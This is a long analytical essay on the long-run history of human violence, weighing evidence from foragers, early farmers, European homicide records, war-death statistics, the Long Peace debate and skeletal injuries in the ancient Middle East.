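Australia is the hardest case for the view that nomadic foragers rarely fought. Until the end of the eighteenth century, only foragers lived on the continent, including on its good land, and they had little contact with farmers outside the far north. Gat (2015), in *Proving communal warfare among hunter-gatherers*, called Australia a "laboratory" for this reason and argued that its people were violent and warlike. Fry disputes his reading of the evidence.

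*Vanished Wars of Australia* (Darmangeat, 2019) is the first systematic survey of fights between Aboriginal groups. It draws on accounts by settlers, castaways, escaped convicts, anthropologists and Aboriginal people, and lists 165 fights from 1803 to 1951, of which 32 probably killed ten or more people. How deadly a fight was depended largely on its form. Twelve of the 29 raids and ambushes killed ten or more people, compared with only three of the 92 open battles, which the two sides held at an agreed place. Thirty-seven of the open battles ended without a death. The usual motives were rights over women and revenge, and almost nobody fought over territory or resources.

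Darmangeat checked the deadliest cases one by one and doubts some of the most famous. One is the often-cited massacre of 80 to 100 people in central Australia in 1875. The anthropologist who described it based his account on a journey he made 47 years later, at age 14, and most of the people who could have known the details were supposedly dead. The two battles that Warner reported among the Murngin, with 14 and 15 dead, are much more credible.

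The survey shows that nomads with few possessions sometimes killed each other in large numbers. It can't show how often, because nobody knows how many people lived in the areas covered or how many quiet years went unreported. Twenty-one of the 32 deadliest fights supposedly took place between 1820 and 1845, when colonists were spreading through the south-east. Darmangeat thinks colonial rule quickly ended such fighting, so the surviving accounts would miss most of it. But smallpox, massacres and the loss of land may also have set Aboriginal groups against each other.

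Darmangeat also looked at what such fights would leave behind in art, bones and weapons, and concluded that archaeologists would hardly be able to detect them. If he is right, the lack of clear evidence for war in the oldest skeletons is weaker support for a peaceful ice age than it first appears.

The three Australian societies have high death rates for foragers, ranking first, second and fourth among Thomson and Halstead's eight societies. All three are from the north and may share customs, so they are less informative than three unrelated cases. Even the highest rate, the doubled Murngin figure of 330, is well below the median of 595 for small-scale farmers. So even if ancient foragers were as violent as the Murngin, farming would still have increased violence.

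### Were most ancient people nomads?

The figure of 122 describes life before farming only if most people then lived in small, mobile, fairly equal bands. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, doubt that they did. They reviewed evidence from 34 regions and 27 Middle Stone Age sites in Africa, and argue that people have lived in many kinds of society for more than 100,000 years. Some were nomads, but others settled beside rivers and coasts rich in food, and some had hereditary ranks. Farmers have since taken over places like the Nile valley, so ethnographers never saw how foragers lived there.

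Two earlier studies had found that recent foragers live on land as productive as farmers' land. Singh and Glowacki object that both studies measured total plant growth, much of which, in a rainforest, is wood, and that both left out the great river valleys where industrial societies now farm. They also argue that contact with farmers and states made some groups more nomadic or more equal. The !Kung, whom scholars most often use as a model of the Stone Age, seem to have had hereditary leaders and named groups with rights to land before herders moved into their territory in the 1920s.

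If many people before farming were settled, the average rate would have been higher than Rutar's 122. The Modoc of California, who were settled foragers, had a recorded rate of 450. If a quarter of ancient people had that rate and the rest had Rutar's, the average would be 204. If half did, it would be 286. But Jomon skeletons from Japan show few signs of violence, which suggests that settled life did not always bring killing.

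We don't know how many people lived in settled communities. At Sungir in Russia, people who died about 32,000 years ago were buried with some 9,000 ivory beads, each of which would have taken about an hour to carve, so somebody there was rich. But Thomson and Halstead report little sign of such wealth or of large settlements before about 40,000 years ago, and the later signs they report are mainly in Europe. The sea has since covered many of the coasts where settled foragers were most likely to live. Rutar notes that even Singh and Glowacki do not claim that complex foragers were the majority. Most people were probably nomads, though this is less certain than textbooks suggest.

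### An inverted U

Rutar combines these findings into a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Violence was moderate among nomads, rose as people settled, stored food and began to farm, and fell again under states. Fry had already described an n-shaped curve, although he thinks war was simply absent for most of human existence. The main estimates in violent deaths per 100,000 people per year are:

| Way of life | Rutar, from ethnography | Thomson and Halstead, from ethnography | Thomson and Halstead, from skeletons |
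|---|---|---|---|
| Nomadic foragers | 122 | 124 | 103 (all foragers before farming) |
| Small-scale farmers | No separate figure | 595 | 277 |
| States | About 19, war only | About 75, world in the twentieth century | No figure |

Rutar represents the peak of the curve with 488, his average for all non-state societies. That average includes the nomads, so it probably understates violence in the settled societies on the list. His figure for states averages conflict deaths since 1400 and leaves out homicide, which in Europe added about 13 deaths per 100,000 people a year between 1425 and 1825.

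Every society in the ethnographic columns lived within roughly the last 200 years, so the columns compare ways of life that existed side by side. Reading them as a historical sequence assumes that ancient nomads behaved like recent ones. The skeletons can be placed in chronological order, and they also show a rise in violence with farming, though a smaller one. This is the main reason to take the rise on the left side of the curve seriously. The decline on the right side has much broader support. Even Fry accepts that violence has fallen from its peak.

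Several explanations for the rise have little to do with how clever or well organized people were. In *Hunter-gatherers on the best-seller list*, Lee (2014) stresses, as Thomson and Halstead do, that foragers with little fixed property could defuse a conflict by moving apart. In *War and peace among the Australian Aborigines*, Helbling finds that settled fishing peoples have far more in common with farmers and herders than with mobile hunters, which suggests that staying in one place matters more than growing crops.

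### Foragers and the twentieth century

The violent death rate among nomadic foragers was about 1.7 times that of the twentieth-century world going by ethnography (124 against 75 per 100,000 people per year) and about 1.4 times going by skeletons (103 against 75). The twentieth-century rate is Thomson and Halstead's estimate. War and genocide account for 60 of the 75, based on an estimated 180 million deaths over 100 years in an average population of 3 billion. The other 15 is their guess for homicide, since they could find no worldwide figures.

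The gap is small enough that modern medicine could account for it. Thomson and Halstead cite research suggesting that the American murder rate would be three to five times higher if treatment of injuries had not improved since 1960. Multiplying the 15 homicides per 100,000 by three to five would give 45 to 75 and raise the twentieth century's total to between 105 and 135, about the same as the foragers'.

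This correction is crude. It probably exaggerates medicine's effect on homicide, because much of the world never had American hospitals, but it also ignores the wounded soldiers whom surgeons saved. Modern weapons work in the opposite direction by making each attack more likely to kill. Pinker considers the point about medicine speculative. Still, a death rate depends on both how often people attack each other and how often the victims die, and people in the twentieth century may have attacked each other at least as often as people in foraging bands did. The years from 2000 to 2019 were much safer, with a death rate less than a thirteenth of the rate before farming.

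Premise 1, that violence has fallen over the long run, therefore depends on the starting point. By the twentieth century, the rate of violence had fallen by a factor of roughly four to eight from its level among small-scale farmers. It had fallen by less than half from its level among the nomads who account for most of our species' past, with a large rise in between.

The rise is a problem for premise 2 as well. Farming began around 10,000 years ago and the first states appeared around 5,000 years ago. In between, and for longer where states came late, larger and more complex societies had higher rates of killing. There is no reason to think farmers were less intelligent than foragers, yet their violent death rate was between 2.7 and 4.8 times as high. A change in how people lived was enough to multiply the rate of killing, so the later fall could also have happened without anyone becoming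 wiser.

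## Has violence kept falling in the past six centuries?

From about 1400, there are enough court records and casualty figures to follow the falling side of the upside-down U. Homicide in Western Europe fell for centuries, but deaths in war rose and fell without a clear trend until at least 1950. Statisticians still disagree about whether the quieter decades since then are a lasting change or luck.

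### Homicide in Europe

Royal judges who came to London in 1278 recorded 145 homicides in the 25 years since the last such visit. That is about six a year in a city of perhaps 40,000, or 15 per 100,000. The killings typically began as quarrels, and two followed a game of chess.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, combined about 390 local estimates of this kind with modern national statistics. His European average was 41 homicides per 100,000 people per year in the fifteenth century, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth, 2.6 in the nineteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The fall from first to last is about thirtyfold. His regional averages show that it happened at different times (figures in brackets rest on fewer than five estimates):

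| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteenth century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | (73) |
| Sixteenth century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| 1700–1750 | 2 | 7 | 3 | (7) | (12) |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

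Homicide fell late and fast in Sweden. Stockholm and other towns had rates of 30 to 60 per 100,000 around 1600, but by 1754 the national rate was 1.3. In the early 1880s the district of Palermo still had a rate of 45, against fewer than 4 in the district of Milan. These differences make it hard to attribute the decline to any cause that acted on the whole continent at once, whether growing self-control, better reasoning or something else. The decline partly reversed after about 1950, when rates rose in all five regions.

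The medieval figures are the least reliable. The annual homicide rate of 110 per 100,000 people for fourteenth-century Oxford comes from four years of records in a town of about 6,000, where six or seven killings a year produce that rate. Hammer, the historian who calculated it, left out two other years with fewer killings because he thought their records were incomplete. For medieval Nuremberg, Martin Schüßler left out the years without a recorded homicide and got rates from 20 to 65. If we include the years in which clerks recorded other crimes but no killings, the average is 7.5.

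Other errors cause medieval killings to be undercounted. Eisner cites a comparison of Amsterdam sources suggesting that as few as a tenth of homicides there may have brought a suspect to court. Courts later became better at catching killers, so these gaps would make the recorded decline smaller than the real one. Even if we ignore everything before 1600, the homicide rate still fell from 11 to 1.4, a factor of about eight. Some of the better local records, including those from Amsterdam and Stockholm, also suggest a fall during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

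Better medicine explains only part of the decline. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of homicide victims died within a day of the attack. Modern doctors could probably save most of the others, which would halve the rate without any change in behaviour. Even the American estimate of a three- to fivefold effect is far too small to explain a thirtyfold decline. Most historians think doctors got little better at treating wounds until the late nineteenth century, and by then most of the fall had happened.

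All of this is about Western Europe, where the homicide rate is now around 1 per 100,000, according to Human Progress' *Homicide rates have declined dramatically over the centuries*. The global rate is about six times as high, and nobody has comparable historical homicide data for most of the world.

### War deaths since 1400

For war, Rutar put together a worldwide series from a catalogue of conflicts by Peter Brecke and more recent databases. It includes civilians as well as soldiers. He averaged the yearly death rates over 15 years at a time, so that a single bad year wouldn't dominate, and then listed the lowest and highest averages in each half-century:

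| Period | Lowest 15-year average (deaths per 100,000 per year) | Highest 15-year average |
|---|---|---|
| 1400–1450 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 1450–1500 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 1500–1550 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 1550–1600 | 3.0 | 7 |
| 1600–1650 | 2.3 | 164 |
| 1650–1700 | 1.1 | 30 |
| 1700–1750 | 1.8 | 83 |
| 1750–1800 | 3.1 | 40 |
| 1800–1850 | 2.2 | 68 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.0 | 29 |
| 1900–1950 | 4.3 | 175 |
| 1950–2000 | 2.2 | 18 |
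| 2000–2022 | 0.3 | 1 |

The worst 15-year average fell from 164 in the seventeenth century to 83 in the eighteenth and 68 in the nineteenth, then reached a new high of 175 with the two world wars. The late nineteenth century included a stretch with a rate of only 1, so the trend could have looked very hopeful in 1900. The fifteenth and sixteenth centuries look calm by comparison, though historians probably know of a smaller share of the wars fought then, especially outside Europe.

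The peaks are high enough to outweigh a large fall in the homicide rate. Fifteen years at 175 deaths per 100,000 people a year add up to 2.6 percent of the world's population. At the fifteenth-century European rate of 41, homicide would take 64 years to kill the same share.

The rate fell from about 20 in 1950 to about 2 by the end of the century, and fell further after that. The sociologist Michael Mann has objected that civil wars in poorer countries replaced wars between states. Rutar replies that most of the additional civil wars were small, so deaths per person from all kinds of war still fell. *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett, 2006) also found that the risk dropped after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The disagreement is over whether the drop will last.

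### Why a quiet period proves little

War deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total. Human height varies far less, so no single person can change the average much. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that American heights kept their real average but varied the way war deaths do. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Until they reached a giant, anyone measuring Americans in random order would meet long runs of tiny people and conclude that Americans are tiny.

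The usual formula for this pattern is a power law, in which the probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). In the 1940s, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed it for wars. Clauset estimated α at 1.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. With that value, the chance that a war exceeds a given size is proportional to size^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as large are only 3.4 times as rare. If 34 wars kill at least 100,000 soldiers each, we should expect about ten of them to kill a million or more.

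Part of the reason is that wars can grow. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines how the intensity of fighting changed within wars from 1946 to 2008, and finds that escalation is fundamental to producing the very large ones. A war that eventually kills millions may look much like a smaller one when it begins.

Random timing would make quiet periods hard to interpret even if all great wars were the same size. Suppose such wars occur at random, 50 years apart on average. The chance of a gap of at least *t* years is then e^(−*t*/50), or about 20 percent for 80 years. The Long Peace, the absence of direct war between great powers since the Second World War, has lasted 81 years. Under the same assumptions, a gap would need to last about 150 years for its chance to fall below 5 percent.

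The 80 years without a great war are still some evidence that such wars have become rarer, though far from proof. If the true average gap between them had doubled from 50 to 100 years, the chance of going 80 years without one would be 45 percent instead of 20 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two averages equally likely would now put the chance that the gap had doubled at 69 percent.

### The dispute over the Long Peace

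Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked at 565 conflicts since the year 1 that killed more than 3,000 people each. They fitted a curve designed for extreme events and found a tail so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite. Since a war can't kill more people than there are, they then capped the curve at the world's population. With death tolls scaled to today's population, the capped curve gave an average of about 37 million deaths for conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, compared with 18 million in the recorded tolls. If the curve holds for wars larger than any so far, the historical average understates the danger.

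Cirillo and Taleb also found that wars killing at least five million people had come 93 years apart on average. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, a gap of 60 years or more would occur about half the time. They concluded that the data were "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. In a later version, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), they call the arrival of wars "incompatible with the idea of a time trend". That goes too far, because data on rare events can fail to reveal a trend that exists.

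Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested how often a period with as few large wars as 1940 to 2003 would occur if the likelihood of large wars never changed. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and called the deadliest quarter "large" (at least 26,625 battle deaths). Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories, keeping the dates of the wars but drawing their sizes at random from the historical list. Sixty-two percent of these histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 percent contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939.

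The 62 percent is the chance of a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. The chance is much lower for a particular stretch. If 24 large wars fell at random across the whole period, the chance that five or fewer would fall in the last 64 years is about 10 percent. That makes luck a less convincing explanation, but the 10 percent figure overstates the evidence against luck, because people chose the dividing line after seeing where the quiet began.

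Clauset's most useful result is that if large wars continue at their postwar pace of one every 12.8 years, it will take another 100 to 140 years for the difference from the old pattern to become statistically significant. So the rate of large wars could have halved after 1940, and a test of this kind would probably miss it for well over a century. Clauset accepts that he can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

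The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was firmer in his 2019 book *Only the Dead*. He fitted one power law to the wars up to 1945 and another to those since, and could not reject the hypothesis that both had the same slope. He also pointed to long periods of peace between the great powers in the nineteenth century that ended abruptly, and expected the current one to end as well. In *An End to War?*, he called the apparent decline "a statistical anomaly".

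Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat answered Cirillo and Taleb in 2016. According to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019), they argued that nobody can conclude that nothing changed after the Second World War without directly comparing the periods before and after it. Averaging over two thousand years could easily hide a change in the last seventy. Pinker and Spagat also described several qualitative changes that suggest a more peaceful world. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel made the direct comparison in work published in 2020. They tested the hypothesis that large wars were the same size before and after 1945 or 1950, and rejected it for some definitions of a large war but not for others.

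*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) estimates from the data when wars became smaller. It uses 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 and models the whole range of battle deaths, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars. The most likely date for the change was 1950, but this is uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War was also possible. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that Pinker had been excited by an earlier version of the calculation, even though it put the start of the more peaceful period at 1965.

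Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of changes. Their method divides the list of wars into segments, and adds a dividing line only if it improves the fit by more than a set penalty. They first tested many such methods on artificial power-law data with one known change, and most failed to find that change and no others. When they applied the best method to two databases of real wars, they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and 1994. The changes on either side of the world wars suggest that the years from 1910 to 1950 may have been exceptionally violent, and that the Long Peace may have been partly a return to normal.

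The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Clauset can't rule out a modest improvement, and the studies that find one can't show that it will last. Both camps also use a narrow measure that counts only battle deaths in wars between states. This measure puts the Second World War at 16.6 million deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb, who include civilians, use 73 million. It also leaves out civil wars, including China's Taiping rebellion, which by most estimates killed at least 20 million people.

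Clauset's choice to count deaths without dividing by population matters even more for premise 1, which is about rates. He objects to dividing because a larger population in Canada wouldn't make a war in Yemen any deadlier. That is a fair objection if we want to know how warlike states are. But the world's population grew about sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so if the number and size of wars stayed the same, the average person's risk of dying in one fell to about a sixth. Premise 1 could therefore be true of war even if Clauset is right and no one has become more peaceful.

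### The conflict figures for 2025

The databases behind most of these studies stop before 2010. The newest figures, for 2025, come from *UCDP* (2026), an announcement by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The program counts fighting that involves at least one government as a conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a year, and as a war if it kills at least 1,000.

- There were 65 conflicts, the most since the count begins in 1946, up from 61 in 2024 according to Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025).
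- Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992.
- Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023.
- Organized violence killed about 244,600 people.

*Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), PRIO's yearly report, uses the same data and gives a total of more than 255,000 deaths, but its summary gives about 245,000. The categories add up to roughly the lower figure: about 153,000 deaths in conflicts involving states, 76,500 in massacres and other attacks on civilians, and 14,500 in fighting between groups such as drug cartels. PRIO ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since 1989.

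A few events again account for most of the total. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, 62 percent of the battle deaths in all 65 conflicts. Deaths in attacks on civilians rose more than fivefold from 2024 to 2025, mainly because of the massacres that followed the fall of El Fasher in Sudan, so the 2024 figure would have been a poor forecast for 2025.

With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the total comes to 3 deaths per 100,000. That is ten times the lowest 15-year average in Rutar's table, and the rate for battle deaths alone is about six times the 0.3 that Pinker gave for this century in 2012. The total rate is still below the highest 15-year average for every half-century from 1400 to 2000, though a single year isn't strictly comparable with an average. The claim that war between states is dying out now looks premature, but the risk to an average person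 is low by the standards of the past six centuries.

The new figures don't settle the statistical dispute either. In 2025 alone, deaths in Russia's war in Ukraine were more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. We would expect three or four large wars between 2004 and 2025 at the pre-1940 pace, and one or two at the postwar pace. Ukraine is the only certain case, which fits the postwar pace better, but with numbers this small it could easily happen at either pace.

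### Nuclear deterrence

The great powers may have stopped fighting each other out of fear. Once two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, neither can gain by starting an all-out war. This is an extreme version of the victim hitting back in the villages' game. Avoiding such a war doesn't require either state to care about the other or to have much foresight.

According to Rutar, the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer credited the peace of the Cold War to nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers. The main rival explanation, the spread of democracy, trade and international institutions, works well within the West. But those ties were weak between the Western and Soviet blocs, which still avoided direct war. Rutar thinks nuclear weapons and the two-power system probably both played an important part in preventing that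 war. When the two-power system ended around 1990, both the weapons and the peace remained. This slightly favours the weapons as the cause, but the United States became the only superpower at the same time, which could also have discouraged challengers.

Nuclear deterrence can't explain all of the decline in violence. The great powers avoided war with each other from 1815 to 1853 and again from 1871 to 1914, long before nuclear weapons existed. Deterrence also can't explain the fall in homicide, and it didn't stop India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, from fighting each other in 2025.

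If deterrence did keep the peace, the absence of great wars may hide a growing danger. Suppose that nuclear weapons cut the yearly chance of a great war from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, but make such a war ten times as deadly. The chance falls to a fifth while the deaths rise tenfold, so the expected number of deaths per year doubles. Yet there would be a 73 percent chance of no great war in 80 years, and for most of that time people could reasonably believe that the world had become safer.

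### The risk of another great war

Clauset's model gives a 43 percent chance that, within any 100 years, at least one war will kill as many soldiers as the Second World War did. On his figures, about 28 wars per century pass the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths. Under the model's power law, each of these has a 1.6 percent chance of reaching the Second World War's 16.6 million. That makes an average of 0.46 such wars per century, and a 37 percent chance of at least one. Clauset's 43 percent is a little higher because he averaged over many versions of the model, each fitted to a different random sample of the data.

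The result is sensitive to α, the slope of the power law. Moving α up or down by its margin of error, 0.07, changes the simple estimate from 37 percent to 23 or 55 percent. The estimate also assumes that the Long Peace changed nothing. If the rate of large wars has really halved, the chance should be lower.

A cruder method uses only the length of the peace. It assumes beforehand that every yearly chance of a war between great powers, from 0 to 100 percent, is equally likely. After 81 years without such a war, the chance of at least one in the next 25 years is then 25/107, or 23 percent. Clauset's 43 percent per century equals about 13 percent over 25 years, but his estimate is for a war that kills 16 million soldiers, and great powers could fight a much smaller one.

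Neither estimate uses information about current alliances, leaders or weapons. A reader could reasonably raise the estimates if tensions between today's great powers seem unusually high, or lower them out of trust in deterrence. But it would take stronger evidence than 81 years of peace to bring the risk for this century down to a percent or two.

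## Are larger and better organized societies more peaceful?

A person's risk of dying in a war can fall just because the population is larger. If a band of raiders can kill five people before it has to run, it kills 5 percent of a village of 100 but only 0.05 percent of a town of 10,000. The raiders are equally violent in both places, and the townspeople are no wiser than the villagers. In 2017 two research teams argued that population size explains why states have lower rates of war death than small societies. If they are right, neither better reasoning nor better government is needed to explain that difference.

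### Why the rate might fall with size

The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt compared yearly deaths from fighting between groups in 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 non-state societies, 19 countries that fought in the First World War and 22 that fought in the Second. In both species, larger populations lost a smaller percentage of their members. The number of deaths was unrelated to community size among chimpanzees but rose with population among humans. *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature* (Godfrey, 2019) quotes Falk and Hildebolt's conclusion that non-state societies are "neither more nor less fundamentally violent" than the countries that fought the world wars. Falk and Hildebolt think small societies are only more vulnerable, much as someone alone in a dark alley is in more danger than someone in a football crowd.

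The other team published its formulas. Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, collected the population and number of fighters of 295 societies, and the fighters and deaths in 430 conflicts going back to 2500 BCE. They fitted two power laws:

- fighters = 0.10 × population^0.86
- deaths in a conflict = 0.04 × fighters^1.18

An exponent below 1 means that fighters increase more slowly than population. An exponent above 1 means that deaths increase faster than the number of fighters. Applied to a small society and a large country, the formulas give:

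| | Small society | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 | 100 million |
| Fighters | 38 | 760,000 |
| Fighters as a share of the population | 3.8% | 0.76% |
| Deaths in one conflict | 3 | 350,000 |
| Deaths per 100 fighters | 8 | 46 |
| Deaths as a share of the population | 0.29% | 0.35% |

The country sends a fifth as large a share of its people to fight, but about six times as many people die per fighter. Oka and colleagues had expected deaths per fighter to fall, because modern armies employ so many cooks, drivers and clerks. They think the number rises mainly because wars between or within states also kill civilians, through massacres, famine and the collapse of public health. In the Biafran war, about 150,000 people fought and around a million died, at most 75,000 of them fighters.

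The two effects roughly cancel out. Multiplying the exponents gives 0.86 × 1.18 = 1.01, so deaths in a conflict would grow almost in proportion to population, and living in a larger society would not make anyone safer. The result is rough because the two formulas come from different sets of data and a country rarely commits its whole army to one conflict. But it goes against the simple version of the argument, including the one Oka gave in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Violence a matter of scale, not quantity, researchers show* (2017). He imagined one conflict with 100 fighters and 50 deaths, and another with 3 million fighters and 100,000 deaths. His team's formula gives about 9 deaths for the first and 1.8 million for the second.

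For the world wars, Oka and colleagues could relate deaths directly to population. They found that deaths were proportional to population^0.82, so a country of 10 million would lose 1.6 percent of its people and a country of 100 million would lose 1.1 percent. But the margin of error on the exponent runs from 0.61 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value at which large and small countries would lose the same share.

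Organization may matter more than population size. When Oka and colleagues fitted the first formula separately to 18 small-scale societies and 277 states, the exponent was 0.96 in both groups. This means that within each group, the share of people who fight is only about 9 percent smaller in a society ten times as large. But the multiplier was 0.08 for small societies and 0.02 for states. Most of the fall in the share of fighters could therefore come from the change to a state, with its paid, specialized army, rather than from gradual growth. However, both multipliers are very uncertain, and observers recorded the small societies while they were fighting, whereas 95 of the states had neither a war nor a military draft.

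Oka and colleagues found no significant difference in commitment to war between small societies and states with a war or a draft, after allowing for size. This is weak evidence that the two are equally committed, because the measure is an exponent, and a small difference in it can mean a large difference in the number of fighters. The exponent averaged 0.94 for small societies and 0.91 for these states. In a country of 100 million, the first would mean 3.3 million fighters and the second 1.9 million.

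### Pinker's objection

Pinker dismissed Falk and Hildebolt's argument as "mindless curve-fitting" in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker*. He argued that the Soviet Union lost far more people than India in the Second World War because Hitler invaded it, and that population had little to do with the difference. He also objected to the claim that war deaths grow exponentially with population. He is clearly right about that, because if larger societies lose a smaller percentage of their people, deaths must grow more slowly than population.

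The comparison is also uneven, because Falk and Hildebolt used figures for non-state societies from surveys over the past two centuries, but figures for countries only from the world wars. At most, they showed that states at their worst resemble small societies in more ordinary times, after adjusting for population size. Oka's casualty formula has a similar gap, because it gives deaths per conflict and leaves out how often conflicts happen. If the small society in the table had a war every two years and the large country had one every 25, their yearly war death rates would be about 145 and 14 per 100,000, even though a single war kills a similar share of each population.

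The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The death rate is the right measure for someone choosing where to live, and it is also what premise 1 is about. A fall in that rate is just as real when it happens because societies are larger as when it happens because people have become gentler. But Falk and Hildebolt are right that the death rate alone can't show whether people have become gentler. To find that out, we should compare societies of the same size. The death rate also can't show that greater intelligence brings better motives.

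### What states do inside and outside their borders

States can lower the death rate by stopping raids within their borders, an effect separate from safety in numbers. Suppose 100 villages of 500 people are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. Neighbouring villages raid each other, and the raids across each shared border kill one person a year. There are 180 such borders, so 180 people die each year, a rate of 360 per 100,000. Now suppose four kings each conquer a block of 25 villages and stop all raiding inside it. Only 20 of the village borders lie between kingdoms. If raiding continues across those as before, 20 people die each year, and the rate falls to 40 per 100,000.

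But the kings can also tax 25 villages and raise an army. If their wars make the frontier nine times as deadly as it was, deaths will return to 180 a year. So states reduce killing overall only if the feuds and raids they stop would have killed more people than their own wars, executions and massacres do.

Pinker thinks states prevent far more violence than they cause. In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) says he compared state and non-state societies to test the "Leviathan" theory, named after Hobbes's book, that a central government reduces violence among its subjects. He cites Thomson and Halstead's estimates of violent death rates, which are higher for foragers and farmers without states than for the twentieth-century world. He also quotes Matthew White, who ranked history's 100 worst atrocities and found that more of them came from the breakdown of authority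 than from its exercise. Pinker accepts that tyrannies can kill huge numbers of people and that the early large states were slave-holding theocracies that practised human sacrifice. He favours a government just strong enough to stop its citizens from killing each other without killing them itself.

The comparison with the twentieth century is a poor test of how government affects violence, because modern states also have schools, hospitals and far more wealth. Early states are a better test because they had kings and laws but little else that a modern country has.

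### Injuries in the ancient Middle East

The most detailed evidence on early states comes from the region where some of the first ones arose. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, collected records of 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over from what are now Turkey, Iraq, Iran, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They counted weapon wounds and head injuries above where a hat brim would sit, because accidents more often injure the head below that line. Of the skeletons, 323, or 9.1 percent, had such injuries. Many of these people survived, so the figure is neither a rate of violent death nor the share of deaths caused by violence.

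Baten and colleagues then estimated how common injuries were in each period compared with the Chalcolithic, or Copper Age, when the first cities and early forms of the state appeared. Converting their results from a logarithmic scale gives these approximate levels, with the Chalcolithic set at 1:

| Period (BCE) | Skeletons | Unadjusted | Adjusted for region, battle sites, royal burials and towns |
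|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic and earlier, 12,000–4500 | 1,186 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chalcolithic, 4500–3300 | 581 | 1 | 1 |
| Early Bronze Age, 3300–2000 | 1,175 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Middle Bronze Age, 2000–1550 | 199 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Late Bronze Age, 1550–1200 | 65 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Iron Age, 1200–400 | 333 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The study's text gives the fall in injuries by the Middle Bronze Age as about 6 percent, which seems to be a mistake. In the adjusted result, injuries fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

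In this region, violence first rose as societies became larger and more complex, and fell only later. Baten and colleagues suggest that the first states were too weak to settle the conflicts that crowding and inequality caused. Later rulers had more control, as Mesopotamian kings built centralized territorial kingdoms from about 2500 BCE and written laws and formal courts spread, mainly between 2400 and 1700 BCE. Long-distance trade also grew. The researchers included droughts, new weapons and population changes in their analysis, but these did not account for the fall in injuries.

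The timing only loosely fits the theory that strong states suppress violence. The Early Bronze Age began 800 years before the centralized kingdoms and lasted 1,300 years, so data for the whole period can't show whether injuries fell before or after the kings took control. In Turkey, which supplied two-thirds of the skeletons, the difference between the Chalcolithic and the Early Bronze Age could easily be due to chance. The clearest fall was in the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean. Baten and colleagues say they can't draw a causal conclusion, and Benati said in Popular Science's *Why societies experience cycles of violence and peace* that he suspected better living standards were responsible instead.

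The later rise is less certain than the fall. Only 65 skeletons date from the Late Bronze Age, and in the adjusted figures the Iron Age has fewer injuries than the Early Bronze Age. If the rise is real, both the breakdown and the growth of organized states may have contributed to it. Several states collapsed around 1200 BCE, during a drought that lasted about 300 years. Then new empires such as Assyria conscripted more of the population, deported whole communities and provoked rebellions.

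Baten and colleagues also argue that Bronze Age kings partly redirected violence towards foreigners. Rulers increasingly relied on professional soldiers and mercenaries, so a farmer near the capital might never have to fight. The researchers cite a low injury rate in Mesopotamia (6.3 percent) and signs of more injuries along its eastern borders, where royal inscriptions describe campaigns. The rate in Iran, to the east, was 18.6 percent. But only two of their 353 Iranian skeletons date from the Early Bronze Age and none from the Middle Bronze Age, so that rate can't show what Bronze Age armies did there. Soldiers who died abroad may also be missing from cemeteries at home, which would make the kingdoms look more peaceful than they were.

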